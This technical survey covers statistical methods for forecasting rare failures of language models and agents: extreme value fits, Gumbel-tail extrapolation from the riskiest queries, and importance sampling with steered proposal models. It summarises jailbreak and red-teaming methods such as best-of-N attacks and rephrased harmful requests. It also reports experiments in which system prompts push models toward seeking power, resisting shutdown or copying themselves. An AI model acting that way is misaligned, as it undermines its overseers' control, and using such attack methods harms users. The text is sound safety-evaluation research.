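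The asymmetry matters most when the fitted ξ is negative and seems to show that failure is impossible. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) applies the method to the ages of very old people in Japan, where the upper limit would be a maximum human lifespan. The interval for that limit extends far beyond the observed ages and may have no upper end when the fitted ξ is close to zero.

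### A test of 2,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator scores 2,000 agent runs, of which 100 exceed the threshold, so ζ is 0.05. The fitted scale σ is 1, and a run fails if its score is at least 8 units above the threshold. No run in the test scored that high. The table shows what different values of the shape parameter imply, with both return levels in units above the threshold.

| Shape ξ | Failure rate per run | Expected failures in 1 million runs | Level exceeded once in 2,000 runs | Level exceeded once in 1 million runs |
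|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| −0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 420 | 7.6 | 38.5 |

With a shape of 0.2, the failure rate is 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 8)^(−5), or about one failure in 2,400 runs. With a shape of −0.15, scores cannot exceed 6.7 units above the threshold, so failure is impossible. If the estimate of ξ is zero with a standard error of 0.1, all four shapes lie within two standard errors of it. The same test results are therefore compatible with either hundreds of failures in a million runs or none.

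Holding σ at 1 exaggerates the spread somewhat, because fitting the same excesses with a larger ξ requires a smaller σ. If σ falls to about 0.8 when ξ is 0.2, and rises to about 1.1 when ξ is −0.1, the two failure rates become roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷, which still differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. The uncertainty in ζ, about 10% either way, is negligible by comparison.

Raising ξ above 0 increases the failure rate by much more than lowering it below 0 reduces it, so the average over plausible shapes is two to three times the rate at ξ = 0 (the middle row). An evaluator who reports only the rate from the best-fitting curve will therefore tend to understate the risk.

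If 2,000 runs produce no failures, counting gives an upper bound of 0.15% by the rule of three, or 1,500 failures in a million runs. The most pessimistic row of the table has 420. At the cautious end of its range, the extrapolation therefore improves on counting only by a factor of three or four, and it needs more assumptions. It does better when failure lies closer to the observed scores or when there are many more scores, but cutting the standard error of ξ to 0.01 would take 10,000 excesses, or 200,000 runs at the same threshold.

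An analyst can fix ξ at zero, which gives an exponential model, and estimate only σ. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) uses a model of this kind after adjusting its data for the season. The interval becomes far narrower, but only because the analyst has assumed a value for ξ, the hardest parameter to estimate.

### The Dutch sea dykes

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm broke through the dykes of the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The water at the Hook of Holland reached 3.85 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The previous record, from 1894, was 3.28 metres. The government set up the Delta Committee, which asked van Dantzig's group to estimate how often the water would rise much higher.

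The group had 69 years of tide records, from 1888 to 1956, and chose an exponential tail, which amounts to setting ξ to zero. One alternative they considered, a log-normal curve with its lower part cut off, fitted about as well and gave almost the same results up to 6 metres. They preferred the exponential because it was easier to handle and left only one number to estimate. They also expected the true curve to bend downwards at very great heights, although they saw no sign of this in the data.

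The group spent most of its effort deciding which tides to include. A line fitted to all the high tides did not match the yearly maxima, because the many low summer tides made it too steep. The group therefore kept only November to January storms whose tracks a meteorologist judged potentially dangerous, and used only the highest tide of each, which left 332 observations. The line through all the tides gave a 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ chance of the water exceeding 5 metres in a given year. Fitting the line to only the selected storms raised that estimate by a factor of 21, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

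On the second line, the level with a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year is 5.13 metres. The record covered less than 1% of that return period. Extrapolating proportionally as far in the agent example would mean going from 2,000 runs to about 290,000. The 10,000-year level, too, depends heavily on the assumed shape. Judging by the slope of the group's line, a ξ of 0.1 would have put it around 7 or 8 metres.

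The committee settled on 5 metres, and one in 10,000 years became the standard for the most exposed parts of the coast. According to PBL, a Dutch government research agency, the committee did another calculation in addition to the extrapolation. It estimated how high the water could have risen in 1953 if every contributing factor had been at its worst, and again got 5 metres. A third calculation compared the cost of dykes with the losses from a flood and gave a much stricter limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year for central Holland. Van Dantzig advocated about 6 metres.

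His group had drawn upper confidence lines alongside its estimate, but the committee agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report to the minister, according to *The 1953 Great Flood*. The committee also feared that readers would take a 125,000-year return period as a promise of 125,000 safe years. The dykes have held since, but that is weak evidence that the estimate is right. If the true chance of exceeding 5 metres were one in 1,000 a year, ten times the standard, there would still be a 93% chance of no such flood in 70 years. The Dutch example is good evidence that the method can support a decision, but nobody will be able to check the estimate for a very long time.

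### Near misses on the road

Traffic offers a quicker check, because crashes are rare at any one place but common enough to count over several years. Engineers have long wanted to use near misses as well. *Innovative Non-Crash-Based Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa's 2004 thesis at Purdue University, lists the drawbacks of crash records: crashes are rare and random, the data arrive late, and reporting is inconsistent. Earlier work with near misses had assumed the same risk at every location. Songchitruksa proposed using extreme value theory instead, and he and his supervisor, Andrew Tarko, published the approach in a journal in 2006.

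The score in such studies is often the post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Shorter gaps are more dangerous and a gap of zero is a crash, so the analyst reverses the sign of the gaps and extrapolates from short gaps to zero. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* measured these gaps in 4,189 lane changes and used both block maxima and peaks over threshold to relate them to lane-change crashes.

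The extrapolated crash rate is sensitive to the shape ξ. Suppose that 5% of lane changes leave a gap of less than one second, and that σ is 0.1 seconds. An exponential tail (ξ = 0) then implies one crash in about 440,000 lane changes, while a shape of −0.1 puts the limit of the tail exactly at a gap of zero and implies no crashes. In a sample as large as the freeway study's, about 210 lane changes would fall below one second. The standard error of ξ would then be about 0.07, so the near misses alone would not be enough to distinguish the two shapes.

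Traffic engineers know that crashes happen, so they can reject a fit that implies crashes are impossible. They can also use crash counts to check whether a location with a high estimate has more crashes. An AI evaluator usually has no such record of failures before deployment, and may take a fit that predicts zero failures as good news.

### Peaks over threshold for language models

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, appears to have made the only full peaks-over-threshold fit to language model outputs so far. He asked whether ξ could reveal differences between models that don't show up in averages. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that may lead to offensive text. The Detoxify classifier then scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

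His pilot was the same size as the example above, with 2,000 prompts and 100 scores above the threshold. In the pilot, adding noise to one model's input seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the effect almost disappeared. All the pilot fits had passed the Anderson–Darling test, so a good fit to 100 excesses evidently does not mean that the estimated shape is right.

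With the larger sample, the test rejected three of the four models' fits on the original 0-to-1 scale. All four shapes were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, ln[s/(1 − s)], which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale and at a higher threshold, all four fits passed, with shapes between −0.18 and 0.

Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the ceiling at 1, where the scores of very toxic completions pile up. The change of scale probably also explains much of the difference. Most of the scores were tiny, and a tiny probability is almost exactly e raised to its logit. If a logit has an exponential tail with scale σ, then e raised to that logit has a power-law tail with shape σ. The same completions can therefore have a light tail on one scale and a heavy tail on the other, so choosing a score is part of the extrapolation.

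Zhou also found a false result that came from trying several thresholds. At one of the five he examined, two models differed in shape by 0.139 and passed every other test, but the shape estimate for one of them was unstable at neighbouring thresholds. When he replaced toxicity with a measure of how improbable each completion was under another model, the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit at any threshold he tested. His data cover one set of prompts and two kinds of score, and he did not try to forecast failure rates. The results still show that the method can go wrong on ordinary evaluation data in ways that a single fit would not reveal.

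He calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models requires at least 1,570 excesses per model. If 5% of answers exceed the threshold, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model. This is practical for short answers, but for an agent whose runs last four hours, it would take about 126,000 agent-hours per model.

Other recent work uses parts of the theory. Angell and colleagues cite it but estimate the chance of meeting a very risky query directly from the observed distribution, without fitting a tail. They split 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains a model so that a forecast from a small set of tasks matches the model's worst scores on a larger set. Jones and colleagues forecast from the riskiest test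 queries with a related method that assumes a Gumbel tail.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses the generalized Pareto distribution in a purely theoretical argument. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits the distribution repeatedly while training a system to hedge financial risk, and chooses the threshold automatically because the losses change as the system learns. No published study appears to have applied the method to complete agent runs and then compared its forecast with failures in deployment.

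### What an agent evaluation must record

The most basic requirement is a score for every run. If the log records only that 2,000 runs passed, there is nothing to extrapolate from. The evaluator also needs the total number of runs, including the uneventful ones, because ζ depends on it. The score should be as fine-grained as possible, since rounding and ties interfere with many of the estimation methods. A judge that rates each run from 1 to 5 would produce too few distinct values for a useful fit.

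The evaluator should keep only the highest score from each run. Scores from successive steps are correlated, so treating them as independent observations would overstate the strength of the evidence. Peaks from different runs may also cluster, for example when many runs use the same faulty tool. Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index θ.

The evaluator should also fix in advance what score counts as a failure, and have reason to think failures come from the same process as the high scores below that level. An agent that gradually uses up a spending limit may meet the second condition. An agent that behaves well until it recognises a particular opportunity for sabotage doesn't, because its scores need not change beforehand. The fitted tail may then describe the ordinary runs perfectly and still miss the failure.

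The Dutch storms are a reason to record the circumstances of each run too, such as the type of task, the agent's tools and permissions, the model version and the date. A test may mix thousands of harmless coding tasks with a few dozen in which the agent can change a live database. If the dangerous scores come mainly from the second group, a fit to all the runs can understate the risk, as including the summer tides did. The evaluator can fit the groups separately, with fewer runs in each fit, but only if the log records which group each run belongs to. The evaluator can also use dates and versions to check whether scores drifted during the test, in which case σ or the threshold may have to vary with time.

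## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from the riskiest test queries

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the main attempt so far to apply tail extrapolation to language models. Their method is similar to peaks over threshold but simpler. It fixes the shape parameter at zero, fits a straight line through the scores of the ten riskiest test queries, and extends that line. They also compared the forecasts with what happened on larger sets of queries.

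### A score for every query

A single answer either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, but a query's elicitation probability p can take any value from 0 to 1. Elicitation probabilities can therefore show that one model is much more likely to fail than another, even when neither failed in testing. For example, neither model might reveal a secret password in a test of 1,000 queries, even though the riskiest queries have a one-in-a-trillion chance of extracting it from one model and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting it from the other.

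Jones and colleagues measured p in several ways. The method that takes the least compute is to write one harmful answer in advance and calculate how likely the model is to produce exactly that text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives p without any sampling. The result is usually tiny because it excludes every other wording of the same answer. If an answer has 15 tokens and each has a 20% chance, its probability is about three in 100 billion.

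They also measured the probability of a single revealing keyword in the prepared answer, given the words before it. This probability is much higher, but using it assumes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply. The most realistic measure is to sample many answers and count how many contain the keyword, but this takes by far the most compute. Most of the experiments used the other two measures, and Angell and colleagues regard this as a limitation.

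The method then converts each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%.

### Fitting and extending the line

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that, among the riskiest queries,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The evaluator ranks the m test queries and estimates S at the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1). (Jones and colleagues don't state this formula, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* infers it from one of their plots.) Ordinary least squares, fitted to the ten highest scores, then gives a and b.

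The score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n by definition. Substituting this into the line gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The published version of this formula has a minus sign in front of b, which is a misprint. The evaluator turns the forecast back into a probability by calculating p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The straight line corresponds to the exponential tail of the Gumbel family, which is the generalized Pareto tail from the previous section with ξ = 0 and scale −1/a.

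Extreme value theory allows two other families, so Jones and colleagues needed a reason to expect this one. They drew an analogy with training, in which a language model's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls as a power of the computation used. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the riskiest query may fall as a power of n. That power law is a straight line on the score scale when plotted against ln n. They offer the analogy as intuition, and the better evidence is that many of their plots look straight at the top.

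### A forecast for 100,000 queries

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% score above −2.0 and the top 0.1% above −1.5. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. The line through the two points rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so it reaches −1.0 at 10,000 queries and −0.5 at 100,000. A score of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 19%, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to cause a failure in about a fifth of the answers to it, even though no query in the test was likely to cause one.

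In the formula, these two points give a = −4.6 and b = −13.8. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would have been 99.6%.

The second logarithm in the score also matters here, because a straight line through the values of ln p would forecast 21% for 10,000 queries and an impossible 380% for 100,000.

### Three measures of deployment risk

The 19% in the example is a forecast of the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. This measure suits a developer who is worried that someone will find one effective query and share it.

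The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level τ. To forecast it, the evaluator finds the n at which the line reaches τ and takes 1/n. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 5.4 million queries, so roughly one query in 5.4 million would have a more than 50% chance of producing the behaviour.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each deployment query once, or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance of failure on query i. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulating deployment queries. They draw a random rank for each query and take its failure probability from the test results for ordinary ranks, or from the fitted line for ranks beyond the top 1/m.

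These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In the example, if the line holds throughout the top 1% of queries, those queries alone would produce about five harmful answers in a deployment of 100,000. The aggregate risk is therefore above 99%, although even the riskiest query would probably get a harmless answer on any one try. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high without any single query being very dangerous.

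### Testing the forecasts on misuse

The largest experiment used requests for help with 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers removed any query that contained the keyword, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. They split the remaining queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They scored the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had no safety training.

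For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores and extrapolated from that, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten. They call the comparison the log-normal method because it assumes −ln p is log-normal. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

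| Forecast | What p measured | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | One prepared answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | One prepared answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | Chosen option | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | Chosen option | 1.05 | 4.1 |

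An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety forecast. The errors varied widely, and 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

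Almost all the probabilities in this test were very small, and the average error was below two percentage points. A forecast of 10⁻¹² where the truth is 10⁻¹⁰ counts as an error of 2 on a log₁₀ scale, although neither value would worry a developer much. The keyword forecasts are more relevant to decisions because they concern queries with a 10% to 90% chance of producing the word. On these forecasts, the Gumbel-tail method was typically wrong by a factor of six, and the log-normal method by a factor of several thousand.

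Some of the remaining error comes from which queries happen to be in the test. When Jones and colleagues averaged the keyword forecasts over 1,000 random test sets, the error fell from 0.8 to about 0.4. A real evaluator has only one test set and can't do this, but increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries also cut the worst-query error from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal method barely improved.

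The results for the largest deployments depend on few independent trials. With 100,000 queries per substance, a deployment set of 50,000 or more allows only one split. That gives at most 76 forecasts for each combination of sizes, and the four models share the same queries.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues consider both methods biased because an unbiased method would underestimate half the time.

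The Gumbel-tail method forecasts Q(n), which at least one of n queries reaches with probability 63%. An evaluator who knew Q(n) exactly would therefore underestimate the worst query in 63% of deployments, so the method's underestimation rate should be compared with 63% rather than 50%. Its rate of 34% is a strong lean towards overestimation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* attributes part of this lean to how the method assigns ranks to the highest scores.

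The riskiest query's elicitation probability also depends partly on chance. Even if the line in the 100,000-query example were exactly right, this probability would range from 12% to 42% in nine deployments out of ten. No forecasting method can remove this variation, so a single number is a poor way to report the result.

### Forecasts from sampled answers

A harmful answer can help an attacker whatever its exact wording, so Jones and colleagues repeated the misuse test with sampled answers. For each substance, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 queries, sampled 100 answers to each and measured how many contained the keyword. If fewer than ten queries produced the keyword, they sampled 500 answers per query. They excluded substances for which a small preliminary test had found a query that succeeded at least half the time.

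The deployment sets contained at most 10,000 queries. The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The average error in the probability itself was 12 percentage points according to the paper's appendix and 17 according to its main text. An evaluator who assumed that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test would have been wrong by 29 points.

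The most useful cases are those in which every test query stayed below 50% but some deployment query went above it. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases. That is encouraging, but an evaluator would also need the false alarm rate to know how much to trust a warning.

Sampling noise also inflates the highest estimates. Suppose that 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and the evaluator takes 100 answers to each. By chance, about 18 of the queries will produce four or more harmful answers. The ten highest estimates will then be mostly 4% or 5%, and a line fitted to them will extrapolate to a tail that doesn't exist. Taking more answers per query would reduce this effect, and so would drawing new samples for the highest-ranked queries.

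### Misaligned choices and red-teaming budgets

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the method works when nobody is trying to cause harm. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. Some of these instructions might make the model more willing to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts and combined them with 107 two-option questions, such as whether the model would accept a temporary shutdown for an update. Here p is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the misaligned option, and the tail consists of the system prompts with the highest p.

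For single questions, the worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the log-normal method. The errors were closer in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, at 14 points for the worst-query forecasts and 18 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. A choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools, and Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

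A last experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the deliberate search for queries that make a model misbehave. The red-teamer can buy many queries from a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forecast based on a small sample from each model predicts which set will contain the most dangerous query. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. Forecast errors matter less here than in a release decision, because a forecast that is too high for both options can still rank them correctly.

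### New queries and repeated attempts

The power law in n differs from the power laws researchers have found when an attacker keeps trying the same request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted such a law to 1,000 random variations of each harmful request and predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success does not follow a clean power law.

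Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why a power law can appear there at all. For a single request, the chance (1 − p)ᵏ that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially, but the average over many requests can shrink much more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average is

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1),

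which is a power law. After many attempts, nearly all the requests that remain unanswered have a p close to zero, so the hardest requests determine how fast the curve falls. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, showed no power law because the attack eventually succeeded on every request.

Jones and colleagues' law depends on the opposite end of the distribution, the queries with the highest p, so an evaluator can't use the exponent from one setting in the other. Repeated-attempt curves forecast how many harmful requests a persistent attacker will eventually get answered, while the Gumbel-tail method forecasts how likely the riskiest of many different queries is to produce the behaviour.

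Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that this second law may reflect how prompts vary within a dataset more than it reflects the model's outputs. The red-teaming experiment supports this, since queries written by Sonnet and by Haiku, aimed at the same behaviour, gave lines of different heights and slopes. A fitted line therefore depends on both the model and the source of queries, so a developer who changes the source has to fit it again.

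### How far the line can be extended

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating and scoring that many. They expect the method to extend to such deployments, since the extra distance looks modest on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest extrapolation they checked. The ten highest scores span only one order of magnitude in rarity, from 10/(m + 1) to 1/(m + 1), whatever the size of the test.

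The assumption that ξ is zero greatly affects forecasts over such distances. The table shows three tails fitted through the same two observed points from the earlier example. Each entry is the forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest query.

| Deployment queries | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 (Gumbel-tail) | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 19% | 56% |
| 1 million | 9% | 37% | 92% |
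| 1 billion | 13% | 80% | over 99.9% |

No query's chance of success could exceed 15% if ξ is −0.2, but if ξ is zero or above, some query will eventually be almost certain to succeed. The Gumbel-tail method assumes ξ is zero, so it can never be used to show that a model has a safe ceiling. Ten scores are too few to tell which tail is right, because the standard error of ξ would be about 0.3. Even if ξ is known to be zero, ten scores give the slope only to within about a third, so the 19% forecast could fall anywhere between 10% and 30%.

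The published method gives no such ranges. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make, along with checking which extreme value family fits each forecast and whether the test reaches the extreme tail. They also suggest refitting the line during deployment as the highest scores in real traffic come in. A developer could then see how quickly the model was approaching a dangerous level, and would not have to extrapolate as far.

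Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when deployment queries differ in kind from the test queries. They hope that past traffic or a small beta test can supply representative queries, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. With 100 answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the most harmful rephrasings. A test set written in one style could therefore miss many of the riskiest queries that real users would send.

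The misuse experiment is hard for outsiders to repeat because the Claude models are closed and releasing the queries could help attackers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead used a game in which users try to extract a password. That paper's forecasts for real toxic prompts were too low, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts for synthetic queries were more often too high. The direction of the error evidently depends on the queries and the behaviour, so evaluators can't treat the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

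*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes giving the method more precise elicitation probabilities as inputs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment and counting how often it occurs, without extrapolating a tail.

Jones and colleagues' experiments all concern single answers. For an agent, the equivalent of an elicitation probability is the chance that a run on a given task ends in failure, which cannot be calculated from a prepared text. Estimating it from 100 four-hour runs of each of 1,000 tasks would take 400,000 agent-hours, and a task with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure would still show no failures about 90% of the time. To reduce the amount of sampling, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank among the riskiest, or using importance sampling to make the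 rare answers common.

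## The view that failures should be made frequent and then corrected for

An evaluator can also study a rare failure in an altered copy of the model that fails often. Both models assign a probability to every answer, so the evaluator can calculate how much the alteration raised the chance of each failure and correct for it. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a particular harmful answer, and the copy has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Each time the copy gives that answer, the evaluator counts it as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This technique is called importance sampling, and analysts in finance and manufacturing used it long before anyone applied it to language models.

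### The estimator and its weights

For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and let q(y) be the probability that the altered copy, or proposal model, gives it. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(y) over all failing answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) · p(y)/q(y).

The right-hand side is the average of p(y)/q(y) over the proposal model's answers, with harmless answers counting as zero. The evaluator therefore draws N answers from the proposal model and computes

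μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), with w(y) = p(y)/q(y),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio w is the answer's weight. To find it, the evaluator runs both models on the finished text and multiplies the ratios of their probabilities for each token. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate, as long as the proposal model has some chance of giving every failing answer that the original can give.

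In the ideal case, the alteration raises the probability of every failing answer by the same factor. Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 answers and the proposal model fails 10% of the time, so every failure has a weight of 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers contains about 50 failures, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or 10⁻⁵. The estimate varies only with the number of failures in the sample. Its relative error is √[(1 − r)/(rN)], where r is the proposal model's failure rate and N is the number of answers, which gives about 13% here. Direct sampling would need about 5.6 million answers for the same precision. If each answer were a four-hour agent run, the 500-answer test would take 2,000 agent-hours and direct sampling would take about 22 million.

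Real alterations raise some failing answers more than others. Let V be the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. By a decomposition in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the relative error is then

√[(1 − r + V)/(rN)].

If the weights' standard deviation is three times their mean, V is 9 and the error in the example rises from 13% to 44%. Getting back to 13% would take 11 times as many answers. A good proposal model therefore has to fail often while keeping different failures in roughly their original proportions. A perfect one would produce only failures, in exactly those proportions, and the true rate could be calculated from a single answer, but nobody can build such a model without already knowing that rate.

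### Rare inputs to a predictable model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a simpler problem, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token and only the input is random. They estimated how often the next token would be a particular target, given a formal description of how inputs are generated. Some of their methods use importance sampling. These methods search for inputs that produce the target, then reweight those inputs by how often they would normally occur. Pernice and Aranguri report that importance sampling performed best in that study. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest targets, the search often finds no suitable input and the estimate is zero.

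Wu and Hilton also estimated rates from activations, the internal numbers from which a model calculates its output. Their method splits the final activations for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so that a thousand inputs yield a million combinations, and counts those that would produce the target. The count is accurate if the two parts vary independently, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, and in practice it tends to overestimate the rates of rare events.

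*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also works with activations but replaces the pairing with multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones. If 10% of activations pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and so on through five thresholds, the rate is one in 100,000. At each stage the algorithm discards the activations below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. It was less biased than Wu and Hilton's method in models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it in models with two. These tests used tiny models producing a single token, so the results may not carry over to the long, partly random answers of a deployed model.

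### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and treat the answer as random. Their proposal model is the original with its activations shifted so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces more failures but makes their weights less equal. To keep the weights more equal, they blend the shifted model's token probabilities with the original's, and they can also have the original model take over the answer after a set number of tokens. They try random combinations of settings on a tenth of the queries, then pick the one that best approximates the perfect proposal model and use it for every query.

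They tested the method on the 313 StrongREJECT queries and five models, comparing estimates from 1,000 altered answers per query with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most of the estimates agreed with the counts. For failure rates near one in 10,000, 500 altered answers were enough, so they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A direct test with 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of showing any failure at that rate. They also gave two of the models harmless queries that could lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, and the reduction was largest where such answers were rarest.

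This comparison is weakest at the low rates where the method would be most useful. A sample of 10,000 direct answers often contains no examples of a failure with a true rate of one in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out queries with a direct count of zero. Some of their estimates are far too low to check with a sample of that size. For one query, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer five times in a trillion.

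Their forecasts for queries outside the evaluation set, which used these estimates, were reliable, but this was an easy test. Each request came in 25 wordings, apparently split at random between the evaluation set and the simulated deployment, so nearly every request in the deployment would also have appeared in the evaluation set in a different wording. The forecasts also give a zero chance of exceeding the highest value in the evaluation set because, unlike the Gumbel-tail method, they don't fit a tail.

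### Training a proposal model for rarer failures

Angell and colleagues need examples of failures to build and tune their proposal model, and these are hard to collect when failures are extremely rare. Iterative unalignment avoids this problem by training the proposal model on a substitute signal that is present in every answer. If the failure is an agent deleting a production database, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command, whether or not the agent has permission to run it. Training raises that probability, while a penalty keeps the altered model close to the original at every token. The penalty grows when the observed weights become too unequal. The signal may favour some harmless answers, which wastes samples, but it should cover every important way of failing.

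The researchers tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with answers of 10 to 50 tokens. In most of these events, the model writes a particular unlikely token at least once. They chose such events because they could calculate accurate reference rates for them. At each step of an answer, they calculated the probability that the token would appear next for the first time, then added up these probabilities. Every answer therefore contributes to the reference rate, even if the token never appears in it, and about a million answers gave the rate of a four-in-a-billion event to within 1%. No similar shortcut exists for a harmful answer that only a judge can recognise.

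For events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers, the method needed about 1,100 altered answers to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million answers. The method's computing time would be roughly 37 minutes, including training the proposal model, compared with 25 days for direct sampling. The method also worked for events as rare as one in a billion. With only 128 altered answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within about a factor of 15.

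The training isn't worthwhile for common events. For an event with a rate of 0.26%, the method took about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling. The method also saved fewer samples when an event could happen in several ways. It cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090 when the model had to write three particular words in a fixed order, but by at most 196 when any order would do. Safety failures can usually happen in many ways, so they may be closer to the second case.

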